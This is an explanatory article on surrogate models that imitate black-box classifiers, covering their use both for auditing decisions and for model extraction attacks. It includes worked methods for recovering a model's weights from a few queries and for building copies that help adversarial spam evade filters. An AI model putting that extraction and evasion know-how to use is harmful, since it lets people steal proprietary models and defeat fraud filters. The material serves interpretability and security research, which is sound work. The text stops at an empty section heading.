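# Surrogate models for explaining and for stealing black-box machine learning models

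## What a surrogate model is and why one procedure serves two purposes

A surrogate model is a machine learning model trained to imitate another model, called the target model. The builder sends inputs to the target, records the outputs, and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. The target's owner may be a bank that scores loan applications or a company that sells predictions over the internet. Outsiders usually can't see the target's parameters (the numbers set in training) or the data it was trained on. They have only query access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs, so the target is a black box to them. Engineers use "surrogate" in much the same sense for a fast approximation of a slow simulation, such as a simulation of the airflow around an aircraft wing.

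People build surrogates of black-box models for two different reasons. An auditor wants to know how a closed model reaches its decisions and hopes to learn this from a simpler imitation. An attacker wants a working copy without getting the owner's consent or paying to collect data and train a model from scratch. Distillation is the general term for training one model on the outputs of another, whoever owns them. Extraction is a narrower term for building a copy of a target model by querying it, and an extraction attack is extraction without permission.

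### The shared loop

Auditors and attackers go through the same steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. They may be real records, random values, or artificial cases that resemble real ones.
2. Query the target on each input and record the answer, which may be a bare label ("reject") or a probability for every possible label.
3. Fit a surrogate to the pairs of inputs and answers.
4. Measure how well surrogate and target agree on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
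5. Choose more inputs, preferably where the two disagree or where the surrogate is unsure, and repeat until the match is good enough or the query budget (the number of inputs the builder can send) runs out.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, except that the surrogate trains on the target's answers instead of the true ones, so it also learns the target's mistakes. Step 4 therefore measures fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Task accuracy, by contrast, is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects a tenth of good borrowers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity rejects the same people, and accepting them would make it more accurate but less faithful. An auditor looking for those rejections needs the surrogate to reproduce them. Agreement on every possible input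 is called functional equivalence. Queries alone can't establish it unless they cover every input or the person querying knows something about the target's form.

### Three queries to a logistic model

Take an invented lender whose model has two inputs, income (x1) and existing debt (x2), each on a scale where 0 is the average applicant. The model is a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs,

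z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2,

and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender approves applications with p above 0.5. An outsider knows that the model has this form but does not know the intercept b or the weights w1 and w2.

The outsider can also calculate z from p, because z is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), called the log-odds. Each answer from the lender therefore gives the outsider one linear equation in the three unknowns.

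| Input (x1, x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | b + w1 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | b + w2 = −2 |

The solution is b = −1, w1 = 1, w2 = −1. An auditor can read the lender's policy from these values. Each additional unit of income multiplies the odds of approval by e, about 2.72, each additional unit of debt divides them by e, and the lender approves exactly when income exceeds debt by more than 1. The auditor can also use the values to explain single decisions. For example, an applicant at (1, 1) gets p = 0.269 and is rejected. A feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution, is +1 for income and −1 for debt. A counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different decision, is the same income with debt slightly below 0.

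The numbers −1, 1 and −1 fully explain the lender's model, and they are also all an attacker needs to copy it completely. The attacker can enter them into a spreadsheet and score every future applicant as the lender does, without paying for another query.

The same method works for logistic models with more inputs. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that d + 1 well-chosen queries recover them all. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would reveal nothing about the effect of debt, because debt is 0 in all three. The result also depends on how precise the answers are. With probabilities rounded to three decimals, as in the table, the debt weight actually comes out at about −1.002. If the lender returned only "approve" or "reject", three answers would fit infinitely many models.

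The example also depends on the outsider knowing the target's form. Suppose the lender's formula had an extra term, 2·x1·x2, so that z = −1 + x1 − x2 + 2·x1·x2. The product x1·x2 is zero at all three queried points, so the answers would be identical and the outsider would build the same surrogate. At (1, 1), the real model would return 0.731 and approve, while the surrogate would return 0.269 and reject. The builder would find this error in step 4 of the loop only by testing some inputs where income and debt both differ from zero.

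### Global and local surrogates

That extra term also shows why surrogates can be global or local. A global surrogate describes the target over its whole range of inputs, and a local surrogate describes it only near one input. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) makes the same distinction between explaining a model as a whole and explaining its behaviour on specific inputs.

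For the lender's formula with the product term, a local linear surrogate around (0, 0) has weights of 1 on income and −1 on debt, while one around (1, 1) has weights of 3 and 1. Both surrogates are accurate near their own points, but debt counts against the first applicant and in favour of the second. A global surrogate with a single weight for debt must therefore be wrong about one of them. Adding the product term would let it match the target everywhere, but it would no longer have just one weight per input, and few people could follow a model with dozens of inputs and hundreds of such terms. The plain logistic model doesn't have this problem because its weights on the log-odds scale are the same everywhere.

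### Where auditor and attacker part

A copy of a model with three parameters also explains it, but a copy of a neural network with millions of parameters does not, so the builder has to decide what the surrogate is for. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, distinguished between training a model for performance, to get a system that does a useful job, and training one for discovery, to understand something. The attacker wants performance and can accept a surrogate as opaque as the target if its outputs are good. An auditor would learn little from such a copy, although they could inspect its internals and query it for free. The auditor wants a surrogate that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and will usually give up some fidelity to get it. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting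 Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, limited their trees to 15 branching points to keep them readable, a limit that an attacker has no reason to accept.

The inputs also differ, at least in the research literature. Craven defines the explanation task as one where the builder has both the network and its training data, and Bastani and colleagues also start from training inputs. Their methods suit an owner who wants to understand their own model. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows no more about the training data than the service discloses. An outside auditor of a closed commercial model has the same limited knowledge, and has to find or invent realistic inputs before using any of the explanation methods.

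The query budget depends on who is building the surrogate. An owner can query their own model as often as their computers allow, while outsiders may have to pay per query. An attacker who wants to avoid those charges benefits from copying the model only if the copy costs less than the queries it will replace. An auditor has no such break-even point and has to judge when the surrogate's description of the model is reliable enough to act on.

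The remaining difference is whether the visitor has permission, which does not affect the mathematics. The lender in the example would receive the same three queries from either visitor.

### How the two lines of work developed

The loop began as a way to explain models. By the early 1990s, neural networks predicted better than decision trees and rule lists on some problems, but people could not easily read them. Researchers tried to translate trained networks into rules, mostly by searching for rules that fitted the network. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast the task as a learning problem because a trained network, unlike most learning targets, can label as many inputs as the learner chooses. Their later tree-building algorithm, TREPAN, used only these labels, so it could in principle describe any classifier.

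Others used the same loop to save memory and computing time. An ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer, is often more accurate than any single member, but it is large and slow. Zeng and Martinez, in *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, cited Craven and Shavlik's work as a forerunner and trained one network to approximate an ensemble of ten. They generated artificial inputs that followed the distribution of each feature in the original data, had the ensemble label them, and trained the single network on the labels. Each label recorded the share of votes for every class rather than only the winning class, so seven votes out of ten became 0.7.

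Over 16 data sets, the resulting network agreed with the ensemble on 93.7% of test cases, compared with 91.6% when they kept only the winner and 88.5% for a network trained on the original data without the ensemble. The surrogate's task accuracy was 78.8%, 0.1 percentage points below the ensemble's, even though the two disagreed on about one case in sixteen. That disagreement would hardly matter to somebody who wanted a classifier that takes less computation to run, but it could matter a good deal to an auditor, depending on which cases were involved.

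Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) named this use of the loop in *Model compression*. They compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models into smaller, faster ones, with search engines, handheld computers and hearing aids in mind. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that researchers had been slow to pursue the idea because they identified a model's knowledge with its parameter values. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, a model with a quite different structure can have it too.

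Much of that mapping sits in the small probabilities. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. Ordinary training almost ignores such ratios because the numbers are so close to zero. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature T. A classifier computes a raw score z_i, or logit, for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities by

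q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

The usual setting is T = 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, raising the small probabilities. The smaller model trains on these softened outputs at the same high temperature and is then used at T = 1. At very high temperatures, if the logits for each input average to zero, this training amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, as Caruana's group had done. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds, the same quantity used to solve for the lender's model.

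On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's softened outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the inputs used for distillation. After they raised the small network's built-in bias towards answering "3", it still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. They chose the size of that correction using the test set itself, so the figure somewhat overstates the method's performance. Even so, the large network's answers about other digits evidently contained a good deal of information about 3s, so someone building a surrogate can learn about regions of the input space they have never queried.

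These experimenters owned both models and could set the temperature. An outsider cannot, but can still compute the softened outputs at any temperature if the service returns precise probabilities for all classes at T = 1, because the logarithm of the ratio of any two probabilities is the difference between their logits. This method doesn't work if the service returns rounded probabilities or only labels.

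By 2015 the idea had many names. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) groups knowledge distillation, model compression, compact approximations, mimicking models and teacher-student models under one heading. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues added another name in the security literature when they described "model extraction attacks" on commercial prediction services. They listed three motives: avoiding query charges, obtaining private training data, and learning how to evade a spam or fraud filter. A year later, without citing that paper, Bastani and colleagues proposed "model extraction" as a way to interpret black-box models and check them for prejudice, and the term has since been used for both explaining models and stealing them.

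## How fidelity is measured and how much each use needs

How faithful a surrogate is depends on which inputs the builder tests, so a precise definition of fidelity has to name them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define fidelity over a stated distribution of inputs, D. For a surrogate S and a target T that return labels,

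fidelity = Pr[S(x) = T(x)], with x drawn from D.

To estimate fidelity, the builder draws a sample of inputs from D, sends it to both models and counts the matching answers. If 950 of 1,000 answers match, the estimate is 95%, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points.

### Agreement on scores

Two models can agree on every label but give different probabilities and feature attributions. The lender from the previous section has log-odds z = −1 + x1 − x2, and doubling every number gives a surrogate with z = −2 + 2·x1 − 2·x2. Doubling never changes the sign of z, so the surrogate approves the same applicants and has 100% label fidelity on any distribution. But where the lender returns a probability of 0.73, the surrogate returns 0.88, and its feature attributions are twice as large as the lender's.

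Anyone who needs the scores therefore needs a measure for scores. A common one is R²:

R² = 1 − mean[(T(x) − S(x))²] / variance of T(x).

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the target's average output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on the wavy curve y = x·sin(x) and fitted a straight line to its outputs. The line's R² was −0.01, so it captured none of the variation in the network's outputs.

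For probabilities, the builder can take the mean absolute difference in log-odds,

(1/n) · Σ |z_S(x_i) − z_T(x_i)|,

or use the total variation distance, as Tramèr and colleagues did, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, that is just the difference between the two probabilities. The choice matters when probabilities are small. If the target puts the chance of fraud at 0.001 and the surrogate puts it at 0.01, they differ by only 0.009 in probability but by 2.31 in log-odds. For 0.50 and 0.59, the differences are 0.09 and 0.36, so the two measures disagree about which error is worse.

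Definitions of fidelity also differ. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local explanations into a few, defines fidelity as an average loss, so a lower number means a better match.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Jagielski and colleagues sort extraction attacks by whether their goal is task accuracy, fidelity or functional equivalence. In the notation above, task accuracy is Pr[S(x) = y], where y is the true answer, and functional equivalence is a fidelity of 1 on every distribution. Jagielski and colleagues also show that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Some attacks recover the weights of small networks directly, but most builders train a copy and aim only for fidelity or accuracy.

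Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. Take a two-class problem in which the target has accuracy a and the surrogate has fidelity f, both on the same inputs. The models disagree on a share 1 − f. Since there are only two possible answers, one model is right and the other wrong whenever they disagree. Let u be the share of inputs on which the target is wrong and the surrogate right. On the remaining disagreements, 1 − f − u, the surrogate is wrong where the target was right. The surrogate's accuracy is therefore

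s = a − (1 − f − u) + u = a + f − 1 + 2u.

The share u can't be larger than the target's error rate, 1 − a, or the total disagreement, 1 − f. It can't be negative either, and 1 − f − u can't exceed a, because the surrogate can't lose more correct answers than the target had. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a + f − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − f|.

For a target with 90% accuracy and a surrogate with 95% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if every disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 95% if every disagreement does the reverse. The same limits apply with more than two classes, as long as the target's accuracy and the surrogate's fidelity add up to at least 100%. Under these limits, Zeng and Martinez's compressed ensemble could have scored from about 73% to 85%. It scored 78.8%, so it corrected nearly as many of the target's errors as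 it introduced.

Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs, so a stolen copy's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity unless the target is almost always right. The copy's accuracy and fidelity can differ by at most the target's error rate. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and each copy's fidelity and accuracy were within one percentage point of each other.

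When a model outputs scores, a surrogate's fidelity to the model and its accuracy on the true outcomes can differ more. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network reached 0.87 against the true costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained on them reached 0.78. This is one small data set, and the regression had the advantage of training on the outcomes it was tested on. Still, the 8% of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what made the network better than a linear model.

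### Rare answers and small groups

If a lender refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but reproduces none of the refusals, which are the decisions an auditor most wants to understand. Reporting fidelity separately for approvals (100% here) and refusals (0%) reveals the problem. So does correcting for chance agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa, (f − c)/(1 − c), where f is fidelity and c is the agreement expected if the two models' outputs were independent and each kept its usual approval rate. Here c is 0.95, so kappa is 0.

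This can easily happen with real data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adjusted a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam so that its predicted pass rates were nearly equal across racial groups. The adjusted model predicted "pass" more than 99% of the time, so a surrogate that always predicted "pass" would have had over 99% fidelity.

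Disagreement can also be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose fidelity is 95% and all the disagreement falls in a group that makes up 6% of applicants. The surrogate then disagrees with the lender's model on 0.05/0.06, or 83%, of that group. Suppose also that the lender approves 10% of the group and 95% of everyone else, and that in every disagreement the surrogate approves someone the lender refuses. The surrogate then approves 93% of the group (10% plus 83%). An auditor who relied on it would see a gap of 2 percentage points in approval rates, when the real gap is 85.

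Balagopalan and colleagues express this kind of error as an identity. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Then

(gap in S) − (gap in T) = mean of (S − T) in one group − mean of (S − T) in the other.

Whether a surrogate distorts the gap in approval rates between groups depends on the direction of its errors. If it wrongly approves as many members of a group as it wrongly refuses, it preserves the group's approval rate but misdescribes individual cases. A dishonest owner can search for high-fidelity surrogates that look fairer than the target and show those to the public, as *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) recounts.

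Balagopalan and colleagues measure how much fidelity varies between groups in two ways. The first is the largest shortfall from the average, max_j (F − F_j), where F is the overall fidelity and F_j is the fidelity in group j. The second is the mean of |F_j − F_k| over all pairs of groups. They applied both measures to neural networks and logistic regressions trained on four data sets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For global surrogates, the largest shortfall was 13.5 percentage points, on the bar exam data, but it never exceeded 0.9 points on the reoffending data. For LIME, which fits a separate linear surrogate around each input, the shortfall reached 21.4 points, although LIME's overall fidelity was always above 85%.

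One reason for such gaps is that fitting minimises the average error. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a single global model is biased towards a group that dominates the data. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a study of healthcare predictions in which explanations had lower fidelity for minority patients, which the study attributed to their underrepresentation in the training data. But group size can't fully account for the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and that oversampling minority groups when training surrogate trees did not reliably close the gaps.

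Fidelity is also harder to measure for small groups. A test set of 1,000 applicants contains about 60 members of a 6% group, and if measured fidelity among them is 90%, the sampling error is nearly 8 points either way. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) had the same problem in a related field, language models that imitate survey respondents. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservative respondents, and the paper describes the difference as only suggestive because the subgroups were small.

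### The choice of test inputs

Fidelity can depend heavily on the inputs used to measure it. The surrogate that missed the lender's extra term, 2·x1·x2, has 100% fidelity among applicants with average income or average debt, but only 76% when income and debt vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The 76% overstates how well the two models match, because they never approve the same applicant in that range. A surrogate that refused everyone would have higher fidelity, at 89%.

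Builders mostly test surrogates on records set aside from real data. Tramèr and colleagues also tested on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, which can reach branches of a decision tree that few real records reach. One of their attacks copied a tree trained on a survey about steak, but it explored only some of the tree's leaves because many gave identical answers and the attack could not tell them apart. The copy matched the tree on 92.45% of test records but only 86.40% of uniform inputs.

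For a spam filter, the result was reversed, with 87.20% fidelity on test records and 100% on uniform inputs. Real emails probably occupy a small part of the input space that uniform sampling almost never reaches, so neither test can safely replace the other.

Fidelity can also be lower on inputs designed to cause errors. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing, using the same data and random seeds as the target. The copies matched the target on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 73.6% of adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them), and 65.7% of uniformly random images. Even 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because the target was about 90% accurate and any two models with that accuracy must agree on at least 80% of the test images.

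Fidelity can also fall when a surrogate is used on data unlike its training data. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but only 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Part of such a drop may come from R² itself, which divides the squared error by the variance of the target's outputs. The same size of error therefore gives a lower R² in a group whose outputs vary less.

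### What each user needs

A thief who wants a substitute for the target needs task accuracy on the inputs that customers send. The copy's behavior on random noise doesn't matter, and it doesn't need to reproduce the target's mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a copy can predict true labels better than the target does while matching it poorly, and such a copy would suit this thief better than a faithful one.

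A thief preparing a further attack needs fidelity. Someone trying to get spam past a filter can test messages on a surrogate and send only those that pass, but this works only if the real filter makes the same mistakes. Fidelity matters most for inputs near the boundary between two labels, where a small change can flip the answer. Researchers often measure success by transferability, the share of adversarial examples made to fool the surrogate that also fool the target. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found that the maximum change allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across twelve papers reporting this figure. Larger changes generally make transfer easier, so the results can't be compared directly. Attacks that try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data benefit from a surrogate that matches the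 target's confidence scores as well as its labels.

An auditor's needs are the hardest to meet because the surrogate has to be faithful for rare groups and rare decisions, and also simple enough to read. These requirements conflict. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, surrogates that used fewer inputs often had larger fidelity gaps between groups.

The auditor can calculate the fidelity needed to answer a question about group approval rates. By the identity above, the surrogate's error in the gap between two groups is at most the sum of its disagreement rates in those groups. If fidelity is 98% in each group, the gap is off by at most 4 percentage points, a bound that 98% fidelity overall doesn't guarantee. With an error of up to 4 points, the auditor can confirm a gap of 20 points but not one of 3.

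The auditor also wants the surrogate to reach its outputs for the same reasons as the original model, which agreement on outputs can't establish. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) compares gradients, which record how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. It defines an "explanation gap" as the squared size of the difference between the two models' gradients and notes that their explanations can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, the lender's model and its doubled surrogate make identical decisions, but on the log-odds scale the surrogate's gradient is twice the lender's.

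### Fidelity against queries

Fidelity also depends on how many queries the builder used. Jagielski and colleagues compared two ways of copying the CIFAR-10 classifier. One trained only on the images the attacker had sent to the target. The other also used the rest of the target's training images, without labels, which is a generous assumption about what an attacker has.

| Training images | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
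|---|---|---|---|
| Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Queried and unlabelled images | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

The methods are 35 percentage points apart at 250 queries and less than 7 apart at 4,000. The table also shows that the method with unlabelled images reached a higher fidelity with 250 queries than the other did with 4,000. A single fidelity figure would not show either of these facts.

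The gap in fidelity between kinds of test input can also change as the number of queries grows. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy matched the original on 98.17% of test records and 94.32% of uniformly sampled inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. A thief who only wanted to score ordinary records could have stopped at 1,112 queries, but anyone who cared about unusual inputs had good reason to continue.

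If the fidelity curve is still rising when the query budget runs out, more queries would probably help. If it has levelled off well below 100%, the surrogate may be too simple to follow the target, like the straight line fitted to x·sin(x), and the builder needs a different kind of model or better-chosen inputs. An auditor can plot a separate curve for each group, because the overall curve may flatten while fidelity in a small group is still poor.

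In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend comparing methods either by their fidelity at a fixed query budget or by the queries they save at a fixed fidelity, with everything else about the attacker held constant. Published results rarely allow this. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that many did not report fidelity. They advise researchers to report fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy, the target's accuracy and the number of queries, and to use the same test set as the work they compare against. They also recommend counting any validation images that the target labels as part of the query budget. Counting these images matters most to an auditor with few queries, who has to divide them between training the surrogate and checking it.

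## Building a surrogate that people can read

A decision tree is a natural choice for a readable surrogate, because anyone can follow a case down its branches and see which conditions decided it. But growing a good tree takes a lot of data. Each split divides the training examples between two branches, so with 400 examples and even splits, a node five levels down has only about 12. The builder can get more labels by querying the target, but has to decide which part of the tree needs them and what inputs to send.

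### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to spend queries where the tree disagrees most with the target, which in their case was a neural network. It works as follows:

1. Have the network label all the training examples and place them in a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf n with the largest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
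3. Generate artificial inputs that meet every condition on the path to that leaf, and query the network until the leaf has at least 1,000 labelled inputs, including training examples.
4. Split the leaf on the condition that best separates the network's labels.
5. Query more inputs in each new leaf, and close the leaf if nearly all of them get the same label.
6. Return to step 2 until the tree reaches its size limit or no open leaf is left.

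The product in step 2 is the leaf's contribution to the tree's total disagreement with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 95% fidelity scores 0.02, and one that receives 10% with 70% fidelity scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. A leaf that receives 1% of inputs and disagrees with the network on all of them scores only 0.01. If the tree reaches its size limit before TREPAN splits that leaf, the surrogate stays wrong on all of those inputs.

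TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions. An m-of-n split tests whether at least m of n conditions hold, for example at least two of "missed a payment", "has no savings" and "has high debt". The algorithm starts from the best single condition and adds others as long as the split improves. One such split can replace several ordinary ones, but it is harder to read.

TREPAN's artificial inputs are a weak point because it draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, ignoring any relation between features. It could generate a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment, and then use up queries and splits on impossible cases like this.

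On four data sets (votes in Congress, heart disease and two DNA problems), fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The heart disease network was 84.5% accurate and the TREPAN tree 81.8%. C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm trained directly on the data, reached 71.0%. The surrogates were also small, and in one of the DNA problems TREPAN needed 10 splits on average while C4.5 needed 155. Craven and Shavlik took small size as a sign that people could understand the trees, but did not test this with people.

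### Sampling inside a leaf

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also queried inside a leaf but generated the inputs differently. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, describing them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within each cluster, but the clusters together can represent relations between features. For example, one cluster might hold young applicants with short careers and another older applicants with long ones.

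The tree starts as a single leaf. For each leaf, the algorithm draws n new inputs that satisfy the leaf's conditions C, has the target T label them, and considers every split of the form "feature x_i is at most t". It scores the splits by how much they reduce the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are:

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[T(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C]

gain = H(C) − H(C and x_i ≤ t) − H(C and x_i > t).

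A leaf where every input gets the same label has an impurity of 0. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and has two equally common labels has an impurity of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and a split that separates the labels perfectly reduces this to 0, a gain of 0.05. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain and stops when the tree is big enough or no split has a positive gain. The factor Pr[C] favours leaves that receive many inputs, much like the reach term in TREPAN, so this algorithm can also neglect small groups.

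An older method, the "born-again trees" of Breiman and Shang (1996), also trained a tree on new inputs labelled by the target. Bastani and colleagues attribute its weakness to rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf being split. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws. The builder can discard inputs before querying the target, so the extra draws mainly use computing time. But with a fixed number of draws, the deepest leaves get very few inputs, and the algorithm has little basis for choosing their splits.

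Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by sampling directly from the part of the distribution inside the leaf. The conditions on the path to a leaf amount to an interval for each feature, s_i < x_i ≤ t_i, where either end may be infinite. Because features are independent within a cluster, the probability that cluster j produces an input inside all the intervals is a simple product. The algorithm therefore reweights the clusters by

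φ'_j ∝ φ_j · Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)],

where φ_j is the cluster's original weight, μ_ji and σ_ji are its mean and standard deviation for feature i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It picks a cluster using the new weights and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval. Every draw lands in the leaf, so 1,000 draws give 1,000 usable inputs at any depth.

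Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample size n grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree can differ from the target model, so fidelity can level off below 100%.

They compared their trees with those built by CART, another standard algorithm, using only the original records, labeled by the target. The table shows some of the results. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and is calculated here against the target's labels. For mean squared error, lower is better.

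| Target | Measure of fidelity | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Dermatology, neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology, random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Student grades, random forest | Mean squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Their method did best in all twelve comparisons, often by a small margin. The largest gain in F1 came on the prostate cancer data, which has only 97 records. Extra labels should help most when there are so few records, but F1 measurements are also least reliable then.

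Bastani and colleagues also checked whether repeated extractions give the same tree. They extracted ten trees from one random forest that predicted diabetes risk and measured the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25. So even with 20,000 samples per node, about a third of the nodes differed between two trees that their method extracted from the same forest. Different trees can still give similar outputs, but an auditor who quotes one branch as the forest's rule may not find that branch in the next extraction.

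Stability also requires many queries. A tree with 15 splits takes at least 30,000 queries at 2,000 samples per node and 300,000 at 20,000, which may be far more than an outsider can make.

### What readers learned from the trees

To test whether people could use the trees, Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree extracted from the diabetes forest and a rule list, a chain of if-then-else statements fitted to the same forest. The students answered questions such as which patients a programme to stop smoking should target. They did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. On a question about which rules applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. In a second task, about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the difference between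 the tree and a set of rules was not statistically significant. The study did not test people without a background in machine learning, such as typical loan officers or patients.

A reader can also understand a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the target. Bastani and colleagues therefore used the forest itself to work out the right answers to four of the diabetes questions. The tree gave the right answer to all four, and the rule list to three.

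Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also classed those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The forest had learned the same pattern, so a clinic that used the forest to allocate preventive care might withdraw care from the people who were benefiting from it. None of these diagnoses ranked among the 40 features with the most overall influence on the forest, because the effect exists only within that group of patients.

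### How size limits fidelity

The invented lender shows why a small tree may be a poor match even for a simple target. The lender approves when income exceeds debt by more than 1, which is a diagonal line on a graph of the two inputs. A tree whose splits each use one input can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If income and debt vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the best staircase with k steps takes 2k splits and disagrees with the lender on a share

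1 / (8(2k + 1))

of applicants. With two splits (approve if income is above 1/3 and debt below −1/3), fidelity is 95.8%, but the tree misses 22% of the approvals. With 14 splits, fidelity is 99.2%. Halving the remaining disagreement takes about twice as many splits each time, while the lender's own formula needs three numbers and is exact.

A surrogate's fidelity at a given size therefore depends on whether its form suits the target. A tree whose splits can combine several inputs, such as those in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), could match this lender with one split. Auditors also use additive surrogates, which sum a separate curve for each input, and surrogates written by a language model.

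In an earlier workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues illustrated the trade-off between readability and performance with the pole-balancing program, which earned a reward of 200. A surrogate tree with 31 nodes earned 190.0 when controlling the cart. One with 7 nodes earned 152.3, but its policy fits in a sentence: push right when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. A CART tree, also with 31 nodes, earned only 35.6, even though it agreed with the program on 83.8% of test cases, compared with 86.8% for the first tree. A difference of three percentage points in fidelity accompanied a much larger difference in reward, presumably because a few wrong moves at bad moments are enough to drop the pole.

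Small trees also leave out weaker influences. Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict students' grades and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and the predictions of the corresponding forests differed between male and female students by an average of 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. For the other three forests, whose trees did not contain gender, the average difference was still 0.11 to 0.32 points. So even if a small tree omits gender, an auditor can't conclude that the target doesn't use it.

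### Converting an ensemble exactly

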